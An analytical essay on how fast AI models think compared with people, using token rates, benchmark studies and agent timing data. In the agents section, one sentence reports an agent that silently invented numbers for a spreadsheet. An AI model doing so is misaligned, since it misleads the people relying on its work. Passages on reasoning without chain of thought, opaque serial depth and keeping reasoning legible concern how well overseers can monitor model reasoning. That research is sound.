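Models also write more because people give them bigger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that, up to a point, the computation a model uses grows with the size of the task, much as a person's working time does. A report that takes a person ten times as long to write as an email will also take a model more tokens, but the extra tokens don't mean the model is generating text more slowly.

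The number of tokens models need to reach a given level of performance has fallen quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. It would finish in less than an eighth of the time if both models generated tokens at the same speed. Epoch AI also notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, so developers can train models to reason more briefly.

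GPT-6 Astra is the clearest recent example of a model that answers sooner because it generates fewer tokens. At its highest setting it used 27,000 output tokens per Intelligence Index task in September, while Claude Fable 5.1 used 78,000 and got the same score. Both models generate roughly 60 tokens a second on their ordinary services, so Astra would need seven and a half minutes per task and Fable almost 22. On coding tasks, Artificial Analysis found that Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol and scored 7 points higher.

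Brevity may hurt performance on some kinds of work. Astra scored about 45 points lower than Sol on GDPval-AA, a test built from tasks in 44 occupations and scored on a scale like chess ratings. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with Sol's 45. The shorter work is an obvious possible cause of the lower score, but the figures don't show that it was.

### When longer reasoning stops helping

Early results suggested that steady gains in performance required steeply increasing amounts of reasoning. In OpenAI's announcement of o1, a hundredfold increase in the computation used to answer raised the model's score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%. If all the extra computation went into longer reasoning at the same generation speed, the user would wait 100 times as long for an answer.

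Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looked for the point where using more tokens stops raising benchmark scores. He plotted scores against the number of tokens models used, averaging the ten best models at each level of token use. The curve flattened for models from every half-year he studied, and in most periods the model that used the most tokens did not have the highest score. The number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew over time, with exceptions such as a test of reasoning over long documents, so newer models can benefit from longer reasoning. Because his averages mix different models, a flat curve could partly reflect which models happen to use more tokens, so it doesn't prove that a given model would stop improving at that length.

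He also compared models trained with different amounts of computation. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about a tenth of the computation needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, or 14 times as many. A smaller model may therefore take longer to answer, even though it generates each token faster. By the rule of thumb Steinhardt used, ten times the training computation goes with a model about three times as large. By Erdil's square-root law, the larger model would run a little over half as fast, but it would need only a fourteenth of the tokens, so it would finish in about an eighth of the time. This estimate is rough because developers now often train smaller models than the rule of thumb recommends. The trade-off also varies by task. When Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models from OpenAI, the larger one gained five times as much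 from each extra token on scientific programming, while the smaller one gained more on a test of tool use.

In a controlled experiment, *The Price of Reasoning* (Jungo and An, 2026) trained two small Qwen models to translate Swiss legal texts. One version of each model learned to reason before translating and another to translate directly. Every version was then tested both ways on about 18,100 sentence pairs. The table shows the results for the larger model, which has 9 billion parameters. COMET is an automatic quality score that earlier work found agreed best with human experts on these texts.

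| Reasoning during training | Reasoning during the test | Output tokens per sentence | COMET score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 58 | 81.7 |
| No | Yes | 1,140 | 82.3 |
| Yes | No | 110 | 80.8 |
| Yes | Yes | 350 | 82.5 |

Reasoning improved the translations, but the best version gained less than one point over the direct translator and wrote six times as many tokens. The model that reasoned without having trained for it wrote more than three times as many tokens as the best version and scored no higher on this measure, so its extra 800 tokens per sentence only made the wait longer. The 4-billion-parameter model gained more, rising from 79.1 to 82.1 with reasoning in both training and testing. It then scored slightly higher than the larger model translating directly, but wrote nearly eight times as many tokens.

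Legal translation requires less reasoning than a mathematical proof, so extra reasoning probably stops helping sooner. The experiment still shows that the length of a model's reasoning depends partly on how its developers trained it, and that one model can write three times as much as another without reasoning any better.

### Whether hidden tokens count as thinking

There is a good case for counting hidden reasoning tokens. Steinhardt based his human rate on inner speech, and hidden reasoning is the closest thing a language model has to that. Measuring only the answer compares a model's final output with a person's unspoken thoughts.

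A low answer speed doesn't mean that a person would finish first. In the worked example, the model that answered at 0.6 times human speed took 102 seconds. A person who had to think through the same 5,000 tokens at 500 a minute, and then speak the 375-word answer at 160 words a minute, would need more than 12 minutes. The model would be about seven times as fast, close to its raw multiple of 6.5. A person who already knew the answer would need only the 2.3 minutes it takes to say it, and the model would be only about 40% faster.

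The argument against counting hidden tokens is that developers can easily inflate them. If a developer doubled a model's generation speed and the length of both the hidden and visible parts of its replies, the human multiple would double but the user would wait just as long. Jungo and An's wordier model would have a higher human multiple on a faster chip, even if its translations arrived later. Users pay for the hidden text and wait for it, but they can use only the final answer.

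The first reading fits the forecast better, because Steinhardt compared models' words with human thinking rather than with human answers. His median of 5 times human speed and his option of 125 times both describe generation speed, and on this reading the comparison with today's services doesn't change. If only the answer counts, most of the lead disappears. The example at 54 tokens a second is barely above his 25th percentile of 0.5 times human speed, and Kimi's own service was below it in May. Cerebras, at 10.7 times, is still above the median but far below 125.

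His estimates of how much work GPT2030 could do depend even more heavily on counting every token. He got 1.8 million years of work by dividing the number of forward passes an organisation could run by a person's 500 tokens a minute. This treats every pass as human-equivalent thought, whether or not anyone reads the result. If ten of every eleven tokens are hidden, the same computing power produces only about 160,000 years' worth of answers. The claim that a model at 125 times human speed could do a day's mental work in minutes also assumes that the model needs no more tokens than a person would, and that neither the model nor the person does any important thinking outside those tokens.

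Steinhardt chose a median of 5 times human speed because more speed brings diminishing benefits, but those benefits depend on how long the user waits for an answer. In the worked example, the answer arrives at an average of 4.9 tokens a second, slightly slower than most adults read non-fiction. Hidden reasoning has offset the gain from faster generation, so customers who already get 6.5 times human speed still have a reason to pay for more.

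## Whether a token measures thought

GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting writes 8 times as many tokens a minute as Steinhardt allowed for a person thinking. To conclude that it thinks 8 times as fast, one has to make three assumptions:

1. People and models both think in words, so counting words measures their thinking.
2. One token from a model represents as much thinking as three-quarters of a word in a person's head.
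3. Thinking happens one token after another, so a higher token rate brings the answer sooner.

None of these is quite true. A model's token rate can overstate how fast it thinks if it pads its reasoning, or understate it if it solves a problem without writing anything down.

### How much thinking one token represents

Steinhardt did not claim that a model's words were equal to a person's, since models are wordy but also produce finished text, which people write slowly. He expected that further training could fix the wordiness, but was less sure that a model could ever be as terse as human inner speech.

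In an online debate about whether AI systems think faster than people, one participant objected to using token rate as a measure of thinking speed. A program that picks tokens at random can run very fast, and better tokens take longer to produce. By token rate, GPT-3.5 thought faster than GPT-4, even though GPT-4 was better at hard problems, and a calculator would think faster than either.

The same participant proposed comparing computation instead, and cited an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion parameters per token and needs about two operations for each. At the 981 tokens a second it reached on Cerebras, it does about 6 × 10¹³ operations a second, roughly a sixteenth of the brain's estimated rate, even though it generates tokens at 118 times human speed.

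Another participant replied that the brain estimate describes the brain's own processing, and that a more efficient process might reach the same conclusions with much less arithmetic. This is a good reason not to measure thinking by operations instead of tokens, since a wasteful program would then be rated a fast thinker. The point about random tokens still stands, however, and a token rate is evidence about thinking only when the model can solve the problem.

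Capable models also differ in how much they get done per token. *When to Think and When to Look* (2025) tested Qwen models that answer questions about images. Increasing model size from 4 to 8 billion parameters, or from 8 to 32 billion, often shortened the typical response about as much as switching to an easier class of question.

### Reasoning length and human solving time

The best evidence that tokens track mental effort comes from a 2025 study by Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they gave human volunteers and reasoning models the same problems, timed the people to the millisecond and counted the models' reasoning tokens. The problems were of seven kinds: arithmetic in numerals, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive reasoning, and ARC puzzles, in which the solver works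 out a rule from pairs of coloured grids.

Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the correlations for DeepSeek-R1, the study's main model. Among problems of the same kind, the correlation averaged 0.57, so token counts accounted for about a third of the variation in human times. Between the seven kinds, it was 0.97. Arithmetic took people the least time and the models the fewest tokens, while ARC puzzles took the most of both.

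Critics questioned what this finding shows. Vankov and colleagues pointed out that a model may write a long passage to work out 2 + 2, which looks more like habit than effort. Dujmović compared the finding to noticing that a bird and a car behave alike in some respects, which would not show that they work the same way. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were describing a pattern in behaviour, not a shared mechanism.

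Hu and Wang's own tests support the pattern. They gave two open OpenAI models arithmetic problems that differed in one respect, such as whether there were two or three numbers to add. The models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. But the match depends on training. Hu and Wang cite earlier work on models that learned to reason by imitating the written reasoning of other models. The imitators produced text of the same form, but their average correlation with human times was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated.

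The match between the number of tokens a model writes and the time people take also varies with the task. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) had 120 people choose the better of two explanations for a pair of events. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair and "they had to make it seem like part of the act"; the better explanation is that his phone rang during a performance. After adjusting for item length, the correlations between human times and token counts ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. DeepSeek V3, which is not a reasoning model, reached 0.20 when told to think step by step. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used invented words, found no general correspondence between human times and token counts, although OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more on items that took people longer.

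Even a perfect correlation would not establish how many tokens equal a second of human thought. Suppose three models solve the same three problems, each generating 100 tokens a second.

| Time a person takes | Tokens from model A | Tokens from model B | Tokens from model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10 s | 200 | 2,000 | 400 |
| 20 s | 400 | 4,000 | 1,600 |
| Model's speed relative to the person | 5 times | Half | 5 times, falling to 1.25 |

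Hu and Wang and Arthur all correlate the logarithms of tokens and human times. On that scale, each of these models correlates perfectly with the human times, even though A is always faster than the person, B is always slower, and C loses most of its lead as the problems get harder.

Steinhardt's 500 tokens a minute is an exchange rate of this sort. It implies that a problem that takes a person 10 seconds should take a model about 83 tokens. The correlations cannot test this, because they would be the same if every token count were ten times larger. De Varda counted tokens instead of seconds because a model's processing time depends more on the hardware than on the effort a problem requires.

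### Answers without written reasoning

People's reasoning can be about as good when their inner speech is blocked, and brain research also gives reason to doubt that thought consists of words. Arthur cites imaging studies in which one set of brain regions handles language and another is active during mathematics and unfamiliar problems. He also cites a 2026 study of people with aphasia, who have lost language abilities through brain damage. The study suggests that logical reasoning does not depend on natural language.

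The MIT researchers suspect that something similar is true of models. A model's written reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when its final answer is right, so the real computation probably isn't done in language.

Making a model answer immediately is one way to test how much it can do without written reasoning, usually called chain of thought (CoT). If the answer is a single token, the model gets one forward pass over the question, and any thinking has to happen inside its layers. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports such a test from September 2026. Astra's instructions were to give the final answer as its very first token, without planning or checking anything. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on some of the tasks, with earlier results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

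| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64 | 89 |
| Predicting a program's test results | 54 | 98 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1 | 55 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |

The mathematics set has 897 problems. Its label, "ryan_math", probably refers to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who has measured how well models solve such problems when they must answer immediately.

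Each task also has an estimate of how long it takes a person. The researchers fit a curve to the results to find a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human time, that the model gets right half the time. GPT-5.5's time horizon was 3.0 minutes, with a margin of error from 50 seconds to about an hour. Astra's, on the mathematics problems alone, was 15 to 24 minutes, depending on the estimation method. The UK AI Security Institute also measured Astra on mathematics and got 30 minutes.

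Astra's horizon across all the tasks is much less certain. It scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets, so there was little data on where its ability ends. A curve fitted to the real short-answer data gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would fail all of them, and got 19 minutes. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. One reader fairly objected that the imaginary failures were an assumption and not evidence, but the assumption is plausible because Astra already fails most of the sudokus and crosswords, which take people far less time.

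A task that takes a person a long time does not necessarily require a long chain of thought inside the model. *Astra can do a concerning amount with no chain of thought* describes a separate test of how many sequential steps a model can take in one pass. Most of its problems are freshly generated, so a model can't have memorised the answers. In one of them, Astra had to start with 12 and apply six rules in turn. The first rule was to subtract 9 if the number was above 10 and otherwise double it. Each of the others was to halve the number if it was even and add a given amount if it was odd. The correct sequence is 12, 3, 8, 4, 2, 1, 10, and Astra answered 10 without writing any steps.

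On such problems, Astra managed about 7.2 arithmetic steps before its success rate fell to half. The next best models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1, managed 4.1. When each step required recalling a fact, such as the birthplace of a person the model first had to identify, Astra managed 3.6 and Gemini 2.8. The researcher relied heavily on language models to do the work and warns that the exact numbers depend on choices in the method.

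A model that takes seven steps can solve problems that take people a quarter of an hour, partly because it can do many things in parallel. In another question, Astra had to find the most common result among 36 sums like 47 × 85 − 11. A person would need 12 minutes at 20 seconds a sum, but the sums don't depend on one another, and Astra answered correctly in one pass.

Adding meaningless tokens to the question can also help. When the time-horizon researchers wrote the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition problem, Astra's score rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contain no reasoning, so the model presumably benefits from having more positions in the text at which to compute. They add little delay because they are part of the input. But on one test of strategic reasoning, ten such tokens lowered the score by 14 points.

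### Reasoning in internal vectors

An ordinary model carries its reasoning forward as tokens, which hold less information than its hidden state. Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues published in 2025, feeds the hidden state back into the model during reasoning. Arthur cites it as evidence that a model can reason without producing words.

Each of Coconut's internal steps still requires a forward pass, so it takes about as long as writing a token. Any time the model saves would therefore come from needing fewer steps. Because the internal steps produce no tokens, the whole period of reasoning would appear as a pause in its measured token rate.

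Recurrent-depth models, also called looped models, do the extra work within each token by sending the hidden state through the same layers several times before choosing the token. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model released in July 2026. It runs through its 22 layers twice, so each token takes 44 layer passes. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs through its 48 layers four times, for 192 passes.

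Looping saves memory, because the model stores only one set of weights for the repeated layers, but it does not save computation. A 22-layer model that runs twice does about as much work per token as a 44-layer model and needs as large a KV cache. Nanbeige's developers found that a third run improved the model too little to be worthwhile. Mixture-of-Recursions, a 2025 design, varies the number of runs for each token, so that easy tokens take less time. An ordinary model did better at the smallest size tested, but at larger sizes the looped design matched it and often did better.

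Looping makes a model look slower when speed is measured in tokens. Suppose a model generates 100 tokens a second, or 12 times the human thinking rate. If its developers make it run through all its layers twice for each token, it will generate about 50 a second, or 6 times the human rate, while doing as much computing per second as before. If the second pass lets it reach the answer in fewer than half as many tokens, the user gets the answer sooner.

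GPT-6 Astra may be an example. Fortune (2026) reports, following The Information, that Astra uses recurrent depth, and that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the recurrence to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka considers the report very likely correct but unconfirmed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of computation in the company's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would also fit a model that has additional ordinary layers instead of recurrence. Either design would help explain why Astra writes more slowly than several rivals, needs fewer tokens and performs so well without written reasoning. Larger size or better training could also explain much of this.

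Tests of open looped models have not settled how much looping helps a model solve problems without written reasoning. In *Astra can do a concerning amount with no chain of thought*, Ouro and Nanbeige solved more problems this way than their general quality as language models would predict. But both models are small, and the researcher calls the results too noisy to read much into.

Safety researchers have proposed measuring a model's opaque serial depth, the longest run of computation that does not pass through something a person can interpret, such as written reasoning. A Google DeepMind paper defines the measure, and Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on it. In an ordinary model, a run ends each time the model writes a token. Looping makes the run longer, and Coconut can extend it over many passes. Two models with the same token rate can therefore differ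 greatly in how much they compute between one token and the next.

### Several attempts at once

A model generates a single reply one token at a time, but an operator can run several copies of the model on the same problem at once. A model that generates 54 tokens a second takes about 93 seconds to reason for 5,000 tokens. Ten copies that start together also finish in about 93 seconds and generate 50,000 tokens between them. Each copy runs at 6.5 times human speed and the group at 65 times, but the user waits as long as for one copy. The extra attempts cost the operator fairly little if the hardware has room for them in the same batch.

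Making several attempts at a problem improves the user's chance of getting a correct answer. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 97%. In practice, attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reasons, so the gain is smaller. The system also needs a way to recognise the right answer, such as a program that checks proofs or a vote among the attempts.

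Parallel attempts can shorten the wait if they replace a long chain of reasoning. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compared one attempt with full written reasoning to several attempts without it, from which a checker picked out any correct proof.

| Set of mathematical proofs | Success with reasoning | Success with several direct attempts | Reduction in waiting time | Reduction in total tokens |
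|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F | 34.8% | 36.4% | 6.5-fold | 3.9-fold |
| ProofNet | 5.5% | 6.9% | 7.2-fold | 4.1-fold |

The direct attempts took less than a sixth of the time and used about a quarter of the tokens. On this task, most of the written reasoning was apparently no more useful than a few extra tries. But the comparison depends on the checker, and both methods failed on most of the problems.

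Some problems can't be divided in this way, because each step needs the result of the one before. In the puzzle that starts with 12, nobody can apply the third rule without the result of the second. Ten copies of a model would each have to go through the same six steps. They could guess the intermediate results and work from each guess, but the number of guesses grows quickly with the number of steps.

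Most real work includes some steps that can be done in parallel and some that have to happen in order. If 80% of a job can be divided among ten copies of a model and the other 20% has to happen in order, the job takes 0.8/10 + 0.2 = 28% of the original time. Ten copies then make it 3.6 times faster, and no number of copies could make it more than 5 times faster. The speed of a single sequence, which Steinhardt forecast, still matters for the part that has to happen in order. A higher token rate shortens that part, provided the model has to write the steps down.

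### Gwern's case for much faster models

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* that current models are nowhere near the limit on their speed. He starts with a programming task that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on Cerebras hardware finished in 1.5 seconds, at 1,500 tokens a second. He wouldn't be surprised if a combination of improvements cut the time to about 10 milliseconds.

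Much of the saving would come from the reasoning. Developers could train a model to drop unnecessary branches, phrase the rest more tersely and use a larger vocabulary, so that each token stands for more text. They could then move the reasoning from words into internal vectors, and train the model to get the same result in a few forward passes. Gwern would also shrink the model itself, run several short lines of reasoning in parallel and pick the best. Developers could wire the final weights into the chip and run it at a much higher clock speed.

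At 1,500 tokens a second, a model generates 15 tokens in 10 milliseconds and 2,250 in the original 1.5 seconds. To reach 10 milliseconds through compression alone, engineers would have to make the output 150 times shorter. If they also made each pass ten times faster, the output would have to be only 15 times shorter.

Reasoning is easier to compress than the final program, because nobody needs to read the reasoning. Fifteen tokens from a vocabulary of a million entries carry at most 300 bits, about as much as 300 characters of English by Shannon's estimate. A longer program would need more tokens, so Gwern suggests designing a programming language for models and having them predict several tokens at once.

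Models now need fewer tokens to reach a given score on hard mathematics, which is good evidence for the first part of his argument, and Astra's immediate answers show that a model can absorb some reasoning into a single pass. But Astra's limit of about seven sequential steps suggests that a long calculation will not fit into a few passes of anything like today's models. Not all the savings would multiply, either. For instance, a model with fewer, wider layers runs faster but has less room for sequential steps. Gwern's figure of 10 milliseconds is a guess about what physics and engineering might allow, and he doubts that anyone would need complicated programs that quickly.

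He cares about the question because speed can substitute for intelligence. A robot hand with a fast enough camera wins every game of rock-paper-scissors by detecting what its opponent is about to play, without any insight into the opponent. If he is right, a model no smarter than a person could have a large advantage in any contest where reacting first matters.

### A three-minute problem answered in one token

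These ideas of speed differ most clearly when a person takes three minutes to solve a problem and a model answers it correctly with one token. This case is realistic, since GPT-5.5's estimated time horizon without written reasoning is three minutes.

Suppose the model normally generates 54 tokens a second and uses 32 billion parameters per token. The question is 200 tokens long, and the reply takes half a second. Processing the question and other fixed delays account for nearly all of that time.

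| Definition of thinking speed | Model | Person | Model's speed relative to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation speed | 54 tokens a second | 8.3 tokens a second | 6.5 |
| Answer speed | 1 token in 0.5 s | 8.3 tokens a second | 0.24 |
| Arithmetic | 2.6 × 10¹³ operations a second | 10¹⁵ operations a second | 0.03 |
| Time to solve the problem | 0.5 s | 180 s | 360 |

Depending on the measure, the model is 360 times as fast as the person, a quarter as fast, or slower still. Answer speed gives the figure of a quarter, which is low because the answer is short. Measuring by arithmetic gives the lowest figure because the model reached the answer with very little computation, which ought to count in its favour.

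Steinhardt's conversion agrees with the last row if one applies it to the person instead of the model. At his rate, three minutes of human thought is 1,500 tokens, and a model that does the same amount of thinking in half a second is working at 360 times human speed. Counted as in his forecast, the model would have done only one token of thought.

The figure of 360 applies only to this problem. With a time horizon of three minutes, the model gets about half of such problems wrong, and on a sudoku it might have no useful speed without writing out its reasoning. If it wrote 5,000 tokens before answering the original problem, the reply would take 93 seconds and the model would be only 1.9 times as fast as the person, although it would still generate text at 6.5 times human speed.

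## Speed measured by finished work

Steinhardt estimated that a model running at 125 times human speed would do a day's mental work in minutes. Eight hours divided by 125 is just under four minutes, but that holds only if the whole job is generating text. Most jobs also involve running programs, waiting for data and getting someone to check the result, and a faster model doesn't shorten any of these. The third measure of speed, after generation speed and answer speed, is therefore the time until someone has a result they can accept.

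Steinhardt named three obstacles to using GPT2030 as a fast workforce. It would be bad at some tasks, it would have to wait for experiments and other data from the outside world, and it could not work unattended for long. He expected the largest gains where these obstacles matter least, as in mathematics, which can be done by thinking and writing alone and where a program can check a finished proof. In machine-learning research, he expected the model to run experiments and write them up by itself while scientists chose the direction and judged the results.

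A faster model can save little time on a task that includes a long experiment. Suppose a model takes one hour to write the code for an experiment that then runs for ten hours. If the model becomes 25 times faster, it writes the code in 2.4 minutes, but the experiment still takes ten hours, so the total time falls only from 11 hours to just over 10.

### Amdahl's law and the Ultrafast results

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, describes this limit. If generating text takes a fraction *f* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, then

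$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

As *s* grows, the overall speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *f*).

Ultrafast is an OpenAI service that runs on Cerebras chips. In August 2026, Cerebras reported that GPT-5.6 Sol finished a sample of tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional work, 5.6 times as fast on Ultrafast as on the standard service. It answered questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects, 6.9 times as fast. OpenAI says Ultrafast generates text up to 14 times as fast as the standard service, so both gains on whole tasks were about half that or less.

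Rearranging the formula gives the share of the original time that the model must have spent generating text. With *S* for the overall speed-up,

$$f = \frac{1 - 1/S}{1 - 1/s}$$

For *s* = 14, this gives 88% for the GDPval tasks and 92% for the exam questions. Instant generation would therefore make the GDPval tasks only about 9 times faster and the exam questions about 13 times faster. In a one-hour GDPval job, the model would spend 53 minutes generating text and 7 on everything else. Ultrafast would cut the 53 minutes to less than 4, and the whole job to just under 11. Doubling the generation speed again would save less than two more minutes.

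These limits depend heavily on the figure of 14, which is OpenAI's maximum and not an average for these tasks. The table shows the results for smaller values.

| Assumed speed-up in generation | GDPval: share of time generating | GDPval: maximum speed-up | Exam: share of time generating | Exam: maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 88% | 8.7 | 92% | 12.6 |
| 10 | 91% | 11.5 | 95% | 20 |
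| 7 | 96% | 24 | 99.8% | Over 400 |

If generation was typically only seven times faster, it took up almost all of the time spent on the exam questions, and faster chips could still bring large gains. The calculation also assumes that the model wrote the same number of tokens on both services, that tools and input processing took equally long on both, and that neither overlapped with generation.

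Cerebras, which sells the hardware, does not give the number of tasks or their individual times. It describes the GDPval sample as "quality-matched", and its exam figure covers only successful work. Its example of an hour-long task finishing in just under nine minutes uses the larger speed-up, from the exam questions. At the GDPval rate, the task would take nearly eleven minutes. Both figures compare the model with itself on slower hardware, not with a person.

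### Agents and people on the same work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's models with professionals on 220 tasks, such as preparing legal documents, spreadsheets and slides. The experts who supplied the tasks said how long each one took in practice, and other experts in the same occupation checked the times. The average was 404 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast, which works out at about 4.5 minutes per attempt. Other professionals compared GPT-5's results with the experts' without being told which was which, and preferred GPT-5's in 39% of cases.

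In a smaller study, *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues hired three freelancers for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and recorded them as they worked. The researchers gave the same tasks to four AI agents. On the tasks that both people and agents completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast.

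However, the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'. In one case, an agent that could not read scanned bills invented plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. The agents ran on older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so the success rates are out of date.

Newer models come closer to human quality on some work. In *Buildrix*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested six Claude and GPT models on eight building-engineering projects, such as modelling a heat pump and predicting when a building would be occupied. The agents averaged 9 minutes per attempt, while the engineers who had done the original work reported taking 8 to 160 hours. The agents scored 78 out of 100 on average, and the engineers scored 84. The agents met every requirement in 79% of their attempts. The engineers' pass rate was 100% because Jiang and colleagues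 accepted a project only if the engineer's own result passed.

*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports median times of 7 to 12 minutes for agents preparing audit papers, against an estimated 2 to 12 hours for auditors. The auditors' estimates leave out review by senior staff and any corrections that follow.

The advantage therefore ranges from less than tenfold to several hundredfold. Much of this spread may come from how researchers measured human time. Wang and colleagues timed people at work and found the smallest advantage, while the other three studies relied on reports or estimates. An engineer's 160 reported hours may include learning about the building and discarding early ideas, whereas the agent starts with a request that already contains the conclusions from that work. The studies also used different tasks, which may explain some of the spread.

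People are still faster than AI agents at many tasks on websites and apps. *ClawBench* (2026) compared people and agents on 153 everyday online tasks. The median time was 266 seconds for people and 593 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 17% of Sonnet's attempts reached the 30-minute limit without success. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests individual parts of an interface, even the fastest agent took 3.7 times as long as a person. The slowest took 21.5 times as long, averaging 72 seconds on a task that would take a person about three.

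An agent using a website has to look at the page, decide what to do, act and wait for the page to change, often dozens of times. Sonnet made a median of 61 calls to its browser tools per task in *ClawBench*. A person can see and click a button in about a second, while a model that writes 100 tokens before each click needs almost two seconds at 54 tokens a second, plus the time to process the new page. Faster generation would shorten the time spent writing, but it wouldn't speed up slow pages or prevent unnecessary clicks.

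*Realtime-Bench* (2026) tested people and models on tasks that keep running while the participant thinks. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than those in the two interface tests, succeeded 52.2% of the time on web tasks, compared with 7.3% for people, probably because people needed longer to understand unfamiliar rules. But across the whole benchmark, Astra succeeded in all three tries on only 36% of tasks. Most of the models took more than a second to respond, which is a serious handicap in a fast game.

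### What a time horizon measures

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports a time horizon for leading models, which is the length of task they can complete. Like the horizons for answers without written reasoning, it measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long they take the model. A model with a two-hour horizon might take 20 minutes or five hours to finish a task that takes people two hours.

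According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. This is partly because they take fewer actions, often writing a program in one go where a person would build it up gradually. They also write code faster and have less to look up. METR does not publish exact running times, because they vary greatly with the company serving the model and the software around it.

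METR's human times come mostly from skilled contractors who worked as quickly as they could but were new to the project. METR thinks these times are probably too long for someone who already does the work every day. An agent that is five times as fast as a contractor may therefore have a much smaller speed advantage over the employee it would assist.

### From an attempt to an accepted result

A fast attempt saves time only if someone can use the result. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated this by imagining an expert who gives a task to the model, reviews the output and does the task personally if the output isn't good enough. If the model takes time *M*, the review takes *R*, the expert's own work takes *H* and the output is good enough with probability *w*, the expected total is

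$$M + R + (1-w)H$$

The professionals who graded the results took an average of 109 minutes the first time they reviewed a task. For GPT-5, the total is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, compared with 404 minutes for the expert working alone. The whole process is only 1.12 times as fast as the expert, even though the model is 90 times as fast per attempt.

The expert could also ask the model to try again. With up to *n* attempts before the expert takes over, the expected time is

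$$(M+R)\,\frac{1-(1-w)^n}{w} + (1-w)^n H$$

The table applies both formulas to GPT-5. Its last row shows what would happen if the model took no time at all.

| | One attempt | Up to three attempts | Retry until acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model working | 4.5 min | 9 min | 12 min |
| Expert reviewing | 109 min | 216 min | 279 min |
| Expert doing the task | 246 min | 92 min | None |
| Total | 360 min | 317 min | 291 min |
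| Speed relative to the expert alone | 1.12 | 1.28 | 1.39 |
| Speed with an instant model | 1.14 | 1.31 | 1.45 |

Removing all of the model's working time would barely change the result, but better outputs would help much more. If 60% of GPT-5's outputs were good enough instead of 39%, a single attempt followed by review would make the process 1.47 times as fast. On these averages, the expert saves time only if more than 28% of the model's outputs are good enough, because otherwise reviewing the bad outputs takes more time than the good ones save.

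GPT-4o was the fastest of the four OpenAI models in this analysis, finishing each attempt 327 times as fast as the expert, but only 12.5% of its outputs won. An expert who tried it once on each task would take about 15% longer than without it, and one who kept retrying would take more than twice as long. GPT-5 was the slowest per attempt but saved the most time overall.

The estimates are probably too pessimistic about GPT-5 because they count an output as unusable unless a grader preferred it to the expert's version. When other experts looked at a sample of GPT-5's losing outputs, they most often called them acceptable but weaker, and rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic. If the expert redid only that 29%, the total would fall to about 185 minutes, making the process 2.2 times as fast. Reviews should also get shorter as people get used to the model, and the comparison leaves out the time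 someone would spend checking the human expert's work.

The formula is too generous in other respects. It assumes that every retry has the same chance of success, but METR found that GPT-5's failures depended strongly on the task. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success on 87.5% of tasks. With the pattern METR found, they would do so on at most about two-thirds.

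Failed attempts can also take longer than successful ones. In *BIABench* (2026), which tests agents on the analysis of biological images, runs with very low scores took a median of 21 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for runs that scored at least half marks. Longer runs of the same task did not generally score better or worse, so the difference is probably because hard tasks take longer and fail more often. An average time per attempt therefore understates the time that retries add, because most retries are on slow tasks.

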